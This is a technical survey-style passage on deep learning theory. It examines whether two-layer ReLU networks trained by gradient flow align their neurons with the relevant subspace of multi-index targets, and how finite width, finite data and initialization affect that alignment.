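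The conjecture concerns training without noise, and letting $T$ go to zero in the noisy theorems doesn't settle that case, because their guaranteed rate of convergence, $2T/C$, vanishes in this limit. The order of the limits also matters. Noisy training first runs for an infinite time, which removes any dependence on the starting point when the minimizer is unique, and the temperature falls only afterwards. Plain gradient flow has zero temperature from the start, so it can stop at any perfect fit, including one with cancelling mass outside $H$.

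## Recovery of the subspace without weight decay

Some proofs show that networks learn multi-index targets without noise and without weight decay to gradually remove the irrelevant components. They instead simplify the problem by changing the inputs, the relative training speed of the two layers, the size of the initial weights, or the order in which the layers train. In one of these settings, the network fits much of the target while its neurons are still nearly perpendicular to $H$.

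### Binary inputs and the merged-staircase condition

In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) study inputs whose $d$ coordinates are independent and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. The target depends on only $P$ of the coordinates, so $H$ is the span of those $P$ axes. The network has the mean-field factor $1/m$ and a smooth activation $\sigma$ in place of ReLU. Its initial input weights are independent and symmetric about zero.

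Flipping the sign of an irrelevant coordinate doesn't change the target, the input distribution, or the initial distribution of neurons. It therefore doesn't change the predictor of an infinitely wide network either, by the symmetry argument used for the sphere. Any two inputs with the same relevant coordinates differ only by such flips, so the output depends only on the relevant coordinates from the start. On the sphere, the output could also depend on the length $\|x_\perp\|$, but for binary inputs this length is always $\sqrt{d-P}$.

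The neurons themselves start almost perpendicular to $H$. Let $z$ be the relevant part of the input, $u$ a neuron's weights on it, and $s$ the length of the neuron's remaining weights. When $d$ is large, the irrelevant coordinates act on the neuron like Gaussian noise, so it contributes on average

$$a\,\mathbb E_G\big[\sigma(u\cdot z+sG)\big],$$

where $G$ is a standard Gaussian variable. As $d$ grows with $P$ fixed, the initial $u$ tends to zero while $s$ tends to a constant. In this limit every neuron starts exactly perpendicular to $H$, and the target determines whether $u$ ever moves.

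Compare the targets $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_2x_3$, and set $s=0$ for simplicity. Early in training the residual is close to the target, apart from a constant that exerts no force on $u$, so

$$\dot u_i\approx a\,\mathbb E\big[f^*(z)\,\sigma'(u\cdot z)\,z_i\big].$$

For the sum, the term $x_1$ pushes $u_1$ directly, so $u_1$ grows in proportion to $t$. The term $x_1x_2$ exerts a force of about $a\,\sigma''(0)\,u_1$ on $u_2$, which is zero until $u_1$ becomes nonzero, so $u_2$ grows like $t^2$. The force on $u_3$ is about $a\,\sigma'''(0)\,u_1u_2$, so $u_3$ grows like $t^4$. For $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, all three forces vanish at $u=0$, and no neuron ever turns towards $H$.

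The general condition is the merged-staircase property. A target has it if one can order its monomials so that each contains at most one coordinate that no earlier monomial contains. The sum above has the property, as does $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_1x_2x_3x_4$. The target $x_1+x_1x_2+x_3x_4$ does not, because $x_3x_4$ introduces two new coordinates.

Abbe and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary for learning from a number of samples proportional to $d$. Without it, the error stays above a positive constant for every learning-rate schedule and every amount of weight decay. Kernel methods need on the order of $d^3$ samples for either example target.

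The condition is also nearly sufficient. For any set of monomials that satisfies it, the network can learn the target for almost every choice of coefficients. An exception is $x_1+x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_4$, which doesn't change if we swap $x_1$ with $x_2$ and $x_3$ with $x_4$. Every neuron starts at $u=0$, which the swap also leaves unchanged, and gradient flow preserves this symmetry, so each neuron keeps $u_1=u_2$ and $u_3=u_4$. The network therefore gives $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_3$ the same coefficient, although only $x_1x_3$ appears in the target, and at least a quarter of the target's mean square remains unlearned.

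The proof of sufficiency uses no weight decay, but it starts all input weights at zero. It first trains the input weights with the output weights fixed, then the output weights with the input weights fixed. The neurons stay in $H$ because the irrelevant input weights start at zero and training does not move them. For the general case, the theorem also uses an activation equal to $(1+x)^L$ near zero, where $L=2^{8P}$, or about 17 million for three relevant coordinates. Pure staircases such as $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ need only a smooth activation with nonzero derivatives at zero up to order $P$.

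If the irrelevant weights don't start at zero, the equations give

$$\dot s=a\,s\,\mathbb E\big[R_t(z)\,\sigma''(u\cdot z+sG)\big].$$

The relative rate of change of $s$ is at most a constant times $|a|$ times the root-mean-square error. If that error has a finite integral over training time, $a$ stays bounded and $s$ tends to a positive limit. Fast convergence therefore leaves some misalignment, as it does for ReLU networks on the sphere.

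Abbe and colleagues also trained both layers together, without weight decay, on the staircase with four monomials, using a network with 100 neurons and 100 inputs. The network learned the monomials in order of degree, and its error closely followed the infinite-width prediction down to nearly zero. The plots show the error and the coefficients of the output, so they support only the claim that the predictor learns $H$.

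The theorem doesn't apply to Hajjar and Chizat's target. When $H$ is the span of $P$ coordinate axes, $\|x_H\|$ equals $\sqrt P$ for every binary input, so the target is constant.

### Gaussian inputs and fast output weights

For Gaussian inputs, a network can fit part of the target long before its neurons align. In *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2023) study a single-index target $\varphi(u_*\cdot x)$, where $u_*$ is a unit vector. The input weight vectors keep length 1 during training, and the output weights train $1/\epsilon$ times as fast as the input weights, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number, not the sign of a neuron.

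Let $s$ now denote a neuron's overlap with the target direction, the cosine of the angle between its input weights and $u_*$. Let $\varphi_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the degree-$k$ Hermite coefficients of the target and the activation, and let $\langle\cdot\rangle$ be an average over all neurons. As the width and the input dimension go to infinity, each neuron follows

$$\epsilon\,\dot a=\sum_{k\ge0}\sigma_k s^k\rho_k,\qquad \dot s=a(1-s^2)\sum_{k\ge1}k\,\sigma_k s^{k-1}\rho_k,$$

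where

$$\rho_k=\varphi_k-\sigma_k\langle a s^k\rangle$$

is the part of the degree-$k$ coefficient that the network has not yet learned. The loss is $\tfrac12\sum_k\rho_k^2$. To fit degree $k$, the network needs $\langle as^k\rangle=\varphi_k/\sigma_k$, and it can reach this value with small overlaps if the output weights are large.

Every overlap starts at zero in this limit. The network first learns the constant part of the target, in a time of order $\epsilon$, by adjusting the average output weight. The linear part then makes $a$ and $s$ amplify each other. If a neuron's output weight initially differs from the average by $a_0$, then until the linear part is nearly learned,

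$$a\approx a_0\cosh\!\Big(\frac{\sigma_1\varphi_1t}{\sqrt\epsilon}\Big),\qquad s\approx\sqrt\epsilon\,a_0\sinh\!\Big(\frac{\sigma_1\varphi_1t}{\sqrt\epsilon}\Big),$$

up to terms that become comparatively small. Here we take $\sigma_1\varphi_1$ to be positive. Both quantities grow exponentially, with $s$ about $\sqrt\epsilon$ times $a$. The linear part needs $\langle as\rangle$ to be of order one, so the growth stops when $\sqrt\epsilon\,a^2$ is of order one. At that point the output weights are of order $\epsilon^{-1/4}$ and the overlaps only of order $\epsilon^{1/4}$.

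The same hyperbolic functions appeared in the solution for a linear target on the sphere, but the two layers were balanced in that case, so the relevant input weight had to grow along with the output weight. Here the input weights have fixed length, and the network can fit the target mostly by changing its output weights.

Berthier and colleagues conjecture that the higher degrees follow one at a time, as in the table. The angles are for $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ with all constant factors set to one.

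| Part learned | Time | Overlaps | Output weights | Angle to $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $\sqrt\epsilon\,\log(1/\epsilon)$ | $\epsilon^{1/4}$ | $\epsilon^{-1/4}$ | 88° |
| Quadratic | $\epsilon^{1/4}$ | $\epsilon^{1/6}$ | $\epsilon^{-1/3}$ | 84° |
| Cubic | $\epsilon^{1/6}$ | $\epsilon^{1/8}$ | $\epsilon^{-3/8}$ | 80° |

At every fixed degree, the angles tend to 90 degrees as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. The predictor still depends only on $u_*\cdot x$, because the neurons' irrelevant components cancel, as they do for the linear target on the sphere. So a good fit is weak evidence of alignment in this regime.

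In July 2026, Gerbelot and Mourrat proved the predictions for the constant and linear parts, including the constant $1/(4\sigma_1\varphi_1)$ in the time needed to learn the linear part. Their proof covers the reduced equations and assumes that all Hermite coefficients of the target and the activation are positive. This assumption excludes ReLU, whose coefficients are zero at odd degrees from 3 upwards.

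The simulations use $\sigma_1=0.5$, $\varphi_1=2$ and initial output weights spread evenly between $-1$ and 1. For these values and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, the theorem's leading-order formula gives a largest overlap of about 0.11 when the network has learned the linear part. Even the best-aligned neuron is then about 84 degrees from the target direction, and its output weight is about 110.

### How a few neurons grow at the quadratic stage

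To estimate the later times, Berthier and colleagues used a simplified model that keeps only one degree $l$. In this model $l\epsilon a^2-s^2$ is nearly constant, much as $a^2-\|b\|^2$ is in an ordinary ReLU network. A neuron grows if its contribution $as^l$ has the sign needed to fit the target. If the contribution has the wrong sign and $s^2<l\epsilon a^2$, the output weight $a$ can't reach zero, and the overlap $s$ shrinks to zero instead. The neuron becomes perpendicular to the target direction and stops contributing to learning.

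After the linear stage, $s^2\approx\epsilon a^2$, which is below $2\epsilon a^2$. In the simplified model, every neuron with the wrong sign would therefore turn back towards $H^\perp$ during the quadratic stage. This resembles the expected movement of negative neurons in Hajjar and Chizat's conjecture, but the neurons in the simplified model keep a nonzero output weight.

Gerbelot and Mourrat found that the model omits an important constraint, which is that the network must preserve $\langle a\rangle$ and $\langle as\rangle$ while it learns the quadratic part. These averages determine the constant and linear parts it has already learned. For equations that include only degrees 0 to 2, they prove that a flow with both averages held fixed approximates the beginning of this stage. In simulations, the fixed-average flow stayed close to these equations, whereas the model with only the quadratic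 part grew without limit much too early.

A simulation of the fixed-average flow also showed that a small fraction of neurons grew very large while the others adjusted to preserve the two averages. The growth is so uneven because the quadratic terms change $a$ at a rate proportional to $s^2$ and $s$ at a rate proportional to $as$. A neuron with twice the output weight and twice the overlap therefore grows four times as fast. Zhou and colleagues found similar competition between neurons with weight decay. Gerbelot and Mourrat don't prove how large the growing fraction is, or that these neurons eventually align with the target direction.

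For the target $|x_1|$, these equations predict no alignment, because $\varphi_1=0$ and overlaps that start at zero stay there. In a finite dimension the initial overlaps are small but not zero, so this prediction results from letting the dimension go to infinity before training starts. The layers are also not balanced, unlike in the conjecture. Output weights can change sign, and Berthier and colleagues observed this for some neurons in a simulation with ten ReLU neurons.

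The theorem also concerns times that shrink to zero with $\epsilon$. It shows that the network can fit the linear part before its neurons align, but doesn't rule out alignment much later.

### One target neuron and very small initial weights

*Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (Chistikov, Englert and Lazić, 2023) proves alignment for a training procedure much closer to Hajjar and Chizat's. The network has ReLU neurons without biases and balanced layers, and both layers are trained by plain gradient flow without weight decay. The setup differs from Hajjar and Chizat's in the data and the initial scale. The training set is finite, and the target is a single neuron $\max(0,v_*\cdot x)$ with $\|v_*\|=1$. Every training input lies within 45 degrees of $v_*$, so all labels are positive and any two inputs are less than 90 degrees apart.

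Multiply all initial weights by a small number $\kappa$. At first the network's output is negligible, so the labels alone determine how the neurons turn. A positive neuron that responds to at least one example turns until it responds to all of them. It then approaches the direction of

$$\gamma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i,$$

the average of the inputs weighted by their labels. A negative neuron turns the other way and stops responding to one example after another. Once it responds to none, it stops moving, and its length is no greater than at the start. The time this takes doesn't depend on $\kappa$.

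In the next phase, the positive neurons form a narrow bundle that grows and turns from $\gamma$ towards $v_*$. The main difficulty is showing that the bundle stays together. Chistikov and colleagues identify a region that the bundle's combined weight vector can't leave, and show that the angles between the neurons can't increase there. All the neurons in the bundle are active on every example, so the network behaves almost like a single linear neuron. The loss eventually decays exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on $\kappa$.

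If training time goes to infinity first and $\kappa$ then goes to zero, every neuron with nonzero weights in the resulting network is positive and points along $v_*$. Both parts of Hajjar and Chizat's prediction hold in this double limit. But for a fixed $\kappa$, the angles between the neurons do not in general go to zero, because the exponential decay of the error limits how far the neurons can turn, as in the linear case. This theorem therefore doesn't establish the conjecture, which keeps the initial weights at a fixed size and takes only training time to infinity.

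The negative neurons also disappear for different reasons in the two settings. With these data, they stop responding to any of the examples, and their remaining mass is of order $\kappa^2$. No neuron can become inactive on every input when the inputs cover the whole sphere.

The theorem applies at any width if at least one positive neuron initially responds to an example and some mild technical conditions hold. A random symmetric start meets these conditions with probability at least $1-(3/4)^m$, or 99.7 percent for $m=20$ neurons. The requirement on the initial scale $\kappa$ is much more restrictive. With 10 examples and 100 neurons, $\kappa$ can be at most about $10^{-1104}$, far below the smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic.

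Experiments suggest that the proof is much too pessimistic. Chistikov and colleagues trained networks with 200 neurons in dimensions from 4 to 1,024, with $\kappa$ ranging from 16 down to about $10^{-8}$. The largest final angle between active neurons decreased as the initial scale decreased.

They also found that the aligned network isn't always the one with the smallest weights. When the number of examples equals the input dimension, some datasets can be fit perfectly by a network whose neurons point in two directions and whose sum of squared weights is smaller than the aligned network's. Gradient flow from vanishingly small initial weights still leads to the aligned network. So small initial weights and weight decay can favour different solutions with finite data, unlike for $\|x_H\|$ with unlimited data.

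### Training one layer at a time

Joint training is hard to analyse because neurons affect one another through the residual. Training one layer at a time from very small weights largely removes this feedback. While the input weights train, the network's output stays close to zero and the forces stay almost the same as at the start. The input weights are then held fixed while the output weights train, which makes the second problem convex.

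Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, describe the same mechanism for deeper networks. They assume each layer starts at a much smaller scale than the one before it. For a short time, interactions between neurons in a layer, and with later untrained layers, then have only a small effect. To leading order, the change in a neuron's input weights $w$ is the sum of a constant term along the average of $y\,x$ and a term along $Cw$, where $C$ is the average of $y\,xx^\top$. For deeper layers, the output of the previous layer replaces $x$.

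*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, a result from November 2025, relies on this simplification for its bound of roughly $d$ samples. The inputs are Gaussian and the target is a polynomial on $H$. The activation is smooth with $\sigma'(0)=0$, so it is approximately quadratic near zero. Neurons start in pairs with equal input weights and opposite output weights, which makes the initial output zero. Up to small corrections, each training step multiplies a neuron's input weights by a constant times

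$$\widehat\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i\,x_ix_i^\top,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the slope of the loss at example $i$ when the network outputs zero. For squared loss, $\ell_i=-y_i$.

With unlimited data and slopes that average to zero, Stein's lemma implies that this matrix maps every vector into $H$. With $n$ samples, the matrix also contains noise of size about $\sqrt{d/n}$ in the irrelevant directions. Multiplying by the same matrix repeatedly, known as power iteration, amplifies directions with large eigenvalues relative to the others, so the components in $H$ come to dominate the noise.

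The number of steps $T$ involves a trade-off. Let $q$ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the noise-free matrix, scaled so that the largest is 1. A random neuron initially has a component of about $1/\sqrt d$ along each relevant direction. After $T$ steps, the weakest relevant component has size about $q^{-T}/\sqrt d$, while the noise has size about $(d/n)^{T/2}$. For the relevant component to be at least as large, we need approximately

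$$n\ge q^2d^{\,1+1/T}.$$

One step requires on the order of $d^2$ samples, while five steps require only about $d^{1.2}$. However, to keep the neurons from collapsing onto the strongest direction, the number of samples $n$ must also be at least on the order of $q^{2T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. The best $T$ is about $\sqrt{\log d/\log q}$, which rounds up to 5 for $d=10^6$ and $q=2$. The required number of samples is then proportional to $d$, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of $d$.

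At the end of the first stage, the neurons lie approximately in $H$ and together span it. This is approximate neuron alignment, but the training step that produces it differs greatly from plain gradient flow. It uses weight decay with strength $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Decay of this strength cancels the old weights completely, so each step replaces them with $-\eta$ times the gradient of the loss.

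This makes negative neurons behave differently from those in the conjecture. The sign of the output weight only reverses the neuron's direction at each step, so positive and negative neurons both align with $H$. With small steps and no decay, by contrast, the approximation of Dandi and colleagues has the second push multiply the initial weights by $\exp(ctC)$, where $c$ can have either sign. For the target $|x_1|$ with its mean subtracted, and with unlimited data, $C$ has a positive eigenvalue along $x_1$ and zeros elsewhere. Neurons with positive $c$ therefore turn towards the $x_1$ axis, and those with negative $c$ turn away from it. Layer-by-layer training thus shows that gradients contain enough information to find $H$, but it does not support the conjecture's claim about negative neurons.

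### Targets that make the first stage slow

For a single-index target with Gaussian inputs, the information exponent is the lowest degree $k\ge1$ at which the Hermite coefficient $\varphi_k$ is nonzero. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath introduced it in 2021 to measure how hard it is for stochastic gradient descent to find the hidden direction. In the reduced equations, a small overlap $s$ grows at a rate proportional to $s^{k-1}$, and in $d$ dimensions a random neuron starts with $s$ of about $1/\sqrt d$. For $k=1$ the rate doesn't depend on $s$, so the time to reach a substantial overlap doesn't grow with $d$. For $k=2$ the time grows like $\log d$, and for $k\ge3$ it grows like $d^{(k-2)/2}$. With $d=10{,}000$ and the constant of proportionality set to one, the times for exponents 1 to 4 are about 1, 5, 100 and 5,000.

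Targets with a linear part, such as $x_1$ and $\max(0,x_1)$, have exponent 1, while $|x_1|$ and $x_1^2$ have exponent 2. Slow targets, such as the Hermite polynomials $x_1^3-3x_1$ and $x_1^4-6x_1^2+3$, have neither a linear nor a quadratic part. These two polynomials have exponents 3 and 4, respectively. The monomial $x_1^3$, however, has exponent 1 because its correlation with $x_1$ is positive.

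The choice of loss can remove this obstacle. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models* includes an experiment whose target is the sum of two degree-4 Hermite polynomials, one in $x_1$ and one in $x_2$. The average of $y\,xx^\top$ is zero, so squared loss provides no initial signal at second order. Networks with four neurons failed to find either direction with squared loss, even with 80 samples per input dimension. With the Huber loss, they found at least one direction once they had about 20 samples per dimension. The Huber loss limits the influence of large labels, and the limited labels do have a quadratic correlation with the inputs.

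For Hajjar and Chizat's target $\|x_H\|$, the lowest nonconstant degree is also 2. Neurons that start nearly perpendicular to $H$ therefore acquire a substantial overlap with it in a time, measured relative to the initial growth rate, that grows only logarithmically with $d$, so a slow start does not explain why the conjecture is difficult.

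## Whether the prediction survives finite width and finite data

The conjecture is about networks with infinitely many neurons and unlimited data. Real networks have a finite width $m$ and usually a fixed training set, and either can prevent exact alignment.

### What changes with finitely many neurons

Hajjar and Chizat note that the symmetries behind the reduction to a single angle are exact only at infinite width. In their training run with $m=1{,}024$ neurons and $d=20$ inputs, the positive and negative contributions don't quite cancel at the start, so the initial output has a root-mean-square size of $1/\sqrt{2dm}\approx0.005$, about 1 percent of the target's. This error pushes neurons in directions that symmetry would rule out at infinite width, and it shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$.

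A finite network also has fewer ways to fit the target exactly. Its output is piecewise linear but $\|x_H\|$ is not when $d_H\ge2$, so the loss can't reach zero. It can fit $|x_1|$ exactly, but each neuron creates a crease in the output along the hyperplane perpendicular to its input weights, and the target has a single crease, at $x_1=0$. For an exact fit, a neuron off the $x_1$ axis must therefore lose its mass or share its hyperplane with neurons that cancel its crease. Neurons that start in random directions don't share hyperplanes. An infinite network can instead cancel creases by spreading positive and negative mass over the same range of directions.

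### How the error can grow with time

Over any fixed period, a wide enough network closely follows the infinite-width equations. But alignment is a claim about the limit of infinite time. The standard bounds on the network's deviation from those equations grow exponentially with time, so no finite width keeps them small forever. Suppose the bound is $e^t/\sqrt m$ for a network of width $m$. Keeping it small until $t=\log d$ requires a width of order $d^2$, and keeping it small until $t=d$ requires a width of order $e^{2d}$. For $d=30$, these widths are 900 and about $10^{26}$.

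Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that a sufficiently wide network comes close to alignment at some large time, not that a network of a given width will stay close to it.

The true error may be much smaller than the bound. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, compare each neuron with a copy that starts in the same place but moves as it would in the infinite network. To leading order, the displacement $\Delta_i$ between neuron $i$ and its copy follows

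$$\dot\Delta_i=D_i\Delta_i-\frac1m\sum_jH_{ij}\Delta_j+\epsilon_i.$$

Here $D_i$ describes how neuron $i$'s velocity depends on its own position, $H_{ij}$ describes how displacing neuron $j$ affects neuron $i$ through the network's output, and $\epsilon_i$ is a sampling error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. The term with $H_{ij}$ can't by itself increase the mean squared displacement, and $D_i$ is proportional to the residual, which shrinks as the network learns. The standard bound uses neither fact and assumes that $D_i$ and $H_{ij}$ always have their largest possible size and always increase the error.

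For the linear target $x_1$, the largest residual has a finite integral over time, so in this approximation the root-mean-square displacement grows at most in proportion to $t$. For the target $\|x_H\|$, that integral is infinite, as shown earlier, but the growth need not be exponential. If the largest residual fell like $1/t$, errors would grow at most like a power of $t$. This estimate ignores squared displacements and the kink in the ReLU, so it suggests that a better theorem may be possible but does not prove one.

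### A bound that lasts beyond logarithmic time

Glasgow and colleagues prove such a theorem for a different target, whose residual stays large for most of training. The inputs are Gaussian and the target is $\sigma(w_*\cdot x)$, where $w_*$ is a unit vector and $\sigma$ is an even polynomial with nonnegative Hermite coefficients and information exponent $k\ge4$. The network uses the same $\sigma$ as its activation. Its input weights stay on the unit sphere, and its output weights are fixed and equal. The infinite-width network reaches any chosen error in a time of order $d^{(k-2)/2}$. The theorem guarantees that a finite network stays close to it until then if the width is at least $d^{13k}$ and the number of samples is at least $d^{11k}$.

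For $k=4$, the time is of order $d$, the width $d^{52}$ and the number of samples $d^{44}$. At $d=30$, that width is about $10^{77}$. With all constants set to one, $d^{52}$ is smaller than the exponential requirement $e^{2d}$ only when $d$ is at least 126. The advance is that the requirement is polynomial in $d$ over a time that also grows polynomially.

The proof relies on the fact that a neuron moves slowly where its velocity changes slowly. A small overlap $\alpha$ with the target direction grows at a rate proportional to $\alpha^{k-1}$, so a small error in $\alpha$ grows at a relative rate only $k-1$ times that of $\alpha$. While $\alpha$ rises from its typical starting size of $1/\sqrt d$ to order one, the error grows by a factor of about $d^{(k-1)/2}$. That is 164 for $k=4$ and $d=30$, compared with $e^{30}\approx10^{13}$ for exponential growth over a time $d$. Glasgow and colleagues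 must also show that neurons don't amplify one another's errors, and that neurons near the target direction are pulled back towards it.

The theorem does not apply to $\|x_H\|$, whose information exponent is 2. With that exponent, some neurons start extremely close to $H^\perp$, where small differences between them can grow exponentially. The pull towards the target directions also requires a target made of finitely many neurons. $|x_1|$ is such a target, but $\|x_H\|$ with $d_H\ge2$ is not, because its mass is spread over a sphere of directions in $H$.

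Another difficulty arises when neurons can gain mass, as the conjecture allows. Glasgow and colleagues give an informal example with a homogeneous activation and information exponent $k>2$. A fraction of roughly $\exp(-d^{(k-2)/k})$ of the neurons starts with an unusually large overlap of $d^{-1/k}$. In the infinite network, these neurons can grow exponentially and fit the target in time of order $d^{(k-2)/k}$. A network of polynomial width has no such neurons and takes time of about $d^{(k-2)/2}$. For $k=4$ and $d=10{,}000$, the rare neurons are a fraction $e^{-100}$ of the total, and the fitting time is about 100 for the infinite network and 10,000 for the polynomial-width one.

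For $k=2$ both powers of $d$ are zero, so the example doesn't show a similar gap for $\|x_H\|$. But the infinite network, unlike a finite one, still starts with neurons arbitrarily close to $H$. With $d=30$, $d_H=5$ and 1,024 neurons, the positive neuron closest to $H$ typically starts about 44 degrees away. Zhou and colleagues cite this problem as a reason the width needed to track the infinite network may grow faster than any polynomial in the desired accuracy. They avoid it by comparing the network with a finite symmetrized one.

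The simulations by Glasgow and colleagues are more encouraging than the theorem. With 32 inputs and widths from 4,096 upwards, they compared each network with a much wider one that contained the same neurons. The squared difference in output fell at least as fast as $1/m$ as the width $m$ grew. During training, this difference shrank almost steadily, while the error in the neurons' positions grew roughly linearly with time. They looked for a multi-index target on which the infinite-width approximation fails and didn't find one.

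### Why small networks get stuck

A very narrow network can also fail because training gets stuck at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, study a target that is the sum of $k$ ReLU neurons with perpendicular input weight vectors of length 1. The network has $n$ neurons with output weights fixed at $+1$, the inputs are Gaussian, and training minimizes the population loss. They prove that the loss has local minima above zero when $n=k$, for every $k$ from 6 to 20.

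Gradient descent found the candidate minima, and a computer then checked with guaranteed precision that a true minimum lies close to each one. Out of 1,000 random starts for each pair of sizes, these shares of runs ended at such a minimum:

| Neurons in the target | Same number in the network | One extra | Two extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none found |
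| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |

In the minimum described for $k=n=6$, five neurons each point roughly along a different target direction, but also partly along the sixth. The remaining neuron points away from the sixth direction. The loss is 0.025, about 0.6 percent of the loss of a network that outputs zero, so a small loss doesn't mean each neuron aligns with a different target direction.

These arrangements remain local minima if we add irrelevant inputs and set their weights to zero. All the neurons then lie in $H$, but the network doesn't fit the target, so alignment with $H$ doesn't guarantee a perfect fit.

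None of this contradicts the theorem of Chizat and Bach, which assumes that the initial neurons cover every direction. At one of these minima, the existing neurons can't lower the loss by moving slightly, but a small positive neuron in some other direction would grow and lower it. A network with neurons in every direction already has that neuron. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) confirms that adding one or two neurons turns several infinite families of symmetric minima into saddle points, where small changes to the neurons can lower the loss.

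### With finite data, least norm need not mean fewest directions

The aligned fit has the least mass of all perfect fits to $\|x_H\|$ on the whole sphere, so weight decay favours alignment. This reasoning can fail on a finite training set, because the data do not constrain the network's values between the training points.

Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford (2022), in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias*, give an example using parity. Each input has $d$ coordinates equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and its label is their product. The label depends only on how many coordinates are negative, which is determined by the sum of all the coordinates, so a function of the single direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$ fits all $2^d$ examples. They measure the size of a function by its $\mathcal R$-norm, the smallest total mass of a network that computes it. The neurons may have biases,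 and a linear function may be added without counting toward the mass.

The one-direction fit has a large norm, of order $d^{3/2}$, because it has to zigzag between $+1$ and $-1$ at $d+1$ closely spaced values. A fit with a smaller norm uses many directions $w$ whose coordinates are all $\pm1$. For each $w$, it includes a narrow bump that gives the right label to the examples with $w\cdot x=0$ and is zero on the others. Each bump has a norm of about $\sqrt d$ and covers a fraction of order $1/\sqrt d$ of the examples, so averaging the bumps over all $w$ and rescaling fits every example with a norm of order $d$. For $d=100$, the zigzag along $(1,1,\dots,1)$ has norm 1,980, while the rescaled average of bumps has norm at most about 503.

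Ardeshir and colleagues prove that every one-direction fit has norm at least $d^{3/2}/(2\sqrt2)$, even if it may miss each label by up to ½. In high dimensions, the least-norm fit must therefore use several directions. If the number of random training examples is small compared with $d^2/\sqrt{\log d}$, then with probability at least ½ every least-norm fit has almost the same error as a network that always outputs zero, although a number of examples proportional to $d$ is in principle enough to identify the parity function.

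A proof that training finds the least-norm fit to a finite dataset would not prove alignment. Parity is an extreme case, since the data occupy only the corners of a cube and the label changes between every pair of neighbouring corners. It shows that least norm does not imply alignment in general, but the implication could still hold for $\|x_H\|$ with many random inputs.

Even when the neurons gather in a few directions, those directions need not lie in $H$. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, study noisy training with weight decay on a fixed dataset, taking the width to infinity before the training time. As the noise then goes to zero, the input weights and biases collapse onto at most $2\mathcal P-1$ directions, where $\mathcal P$ is the number of ways a hyperplane can split the training inputs into two groups. This bound depends on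 the positions of the inputs and would be the same if the labels depended on every coordinate.

### How closely finite data lets neurons align

In classification, training on more data brings the neurons closer to $H$ at a measurable rate. In *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*, Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks with 10,000 neurons on Gaussian inputs whose labels depended only on $x_H$. In their main example, the label was negative for $x_1$ between about $-0.3$ and $1.19$ and positive elsewhere. They used the hinge loss, which is zero for any example the network classifies correctly with enough margin.

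Their amplification factor compares the relevant and irrelevant input weights, after correcting for the number of coordinates:

$$\Lambda=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j\|b_{j,H}\|^2/d_H}{\sum_j\|b_{j,\perp}\|^2/(d-d_H)}}.$$

$\Lambda$ starts near 1. In the lazy regime it stays there, but when the network's output starts at a very small scale, $\Lambda$ grows to a size proportional to $\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the number of training examples. The labels first turn each neuron towards one of a few preferred directions. With unlimited data, these directions would lie in $H$. With $p$ examples, random correlations of order $1/\sqrt p$ between the labels and the irrelevant coordinates tilt them out of $H$ by about that much. In the experiments, $\Lambda$ kept the same scaling while the network fitted the data.

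For a neuron with amplification factor $\Lambda$, the angle to $H$ satisfies $\tan\theta=\sqrt{(d-d_H)/d_H}/\Lambda$. With $d=30$ and $d_H=5$, the angle is 66 degrees at $\Lambda=1$. If the constant in the $\sqrt p$ law were one, the angle would fall to 1.3 degrees with 10,000 examples and 0.13 degrees with a million. Finite data therefore prevents exact alignment, but the angle can still be very small.

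The compression also explains most of the advantage over lazy training. When Paccolat and colleagues shrank the irrelevant coordinates by the same factor before training a lazy network, its error closely matched that of the network that had learned the compression. For a one-dimensional $H$, they predict that the test error falls like $p^{-d/(3d-2)}$ in the lazy regime and $p^{-(2d-1)/(3d-2)}$ outside it. With 10 inputs, ten times as much data would divide the error by about 2.3 in the lazy regime and 4.8 outside it.

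These networks start with a very small output, so the result is weak evidence about what happens with the ordinary initial weights that the conjecture assumes. It provides no evidence about whether negative mass vanishes, because a classifier needs outputs of both signs. The 2026 run by Zhou and colleagues started with weights of ordinary size, but it used a single training set, so it can't show how alignment depends on the amount of data.

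### How to tell the two kinds of learning apart

One can test whether the predictor has learned $H$ by changing $x_\perp$ while keeping $x_H$ fixed and checking whether the output changes. The test should vary the length of $x_\perp$, as Hajjar and Chizat did, because rotating $x_\perp$ never affects the output of the infinite network. In a finite network, the change in output under rotation measures how far the network is from exact symmetry.

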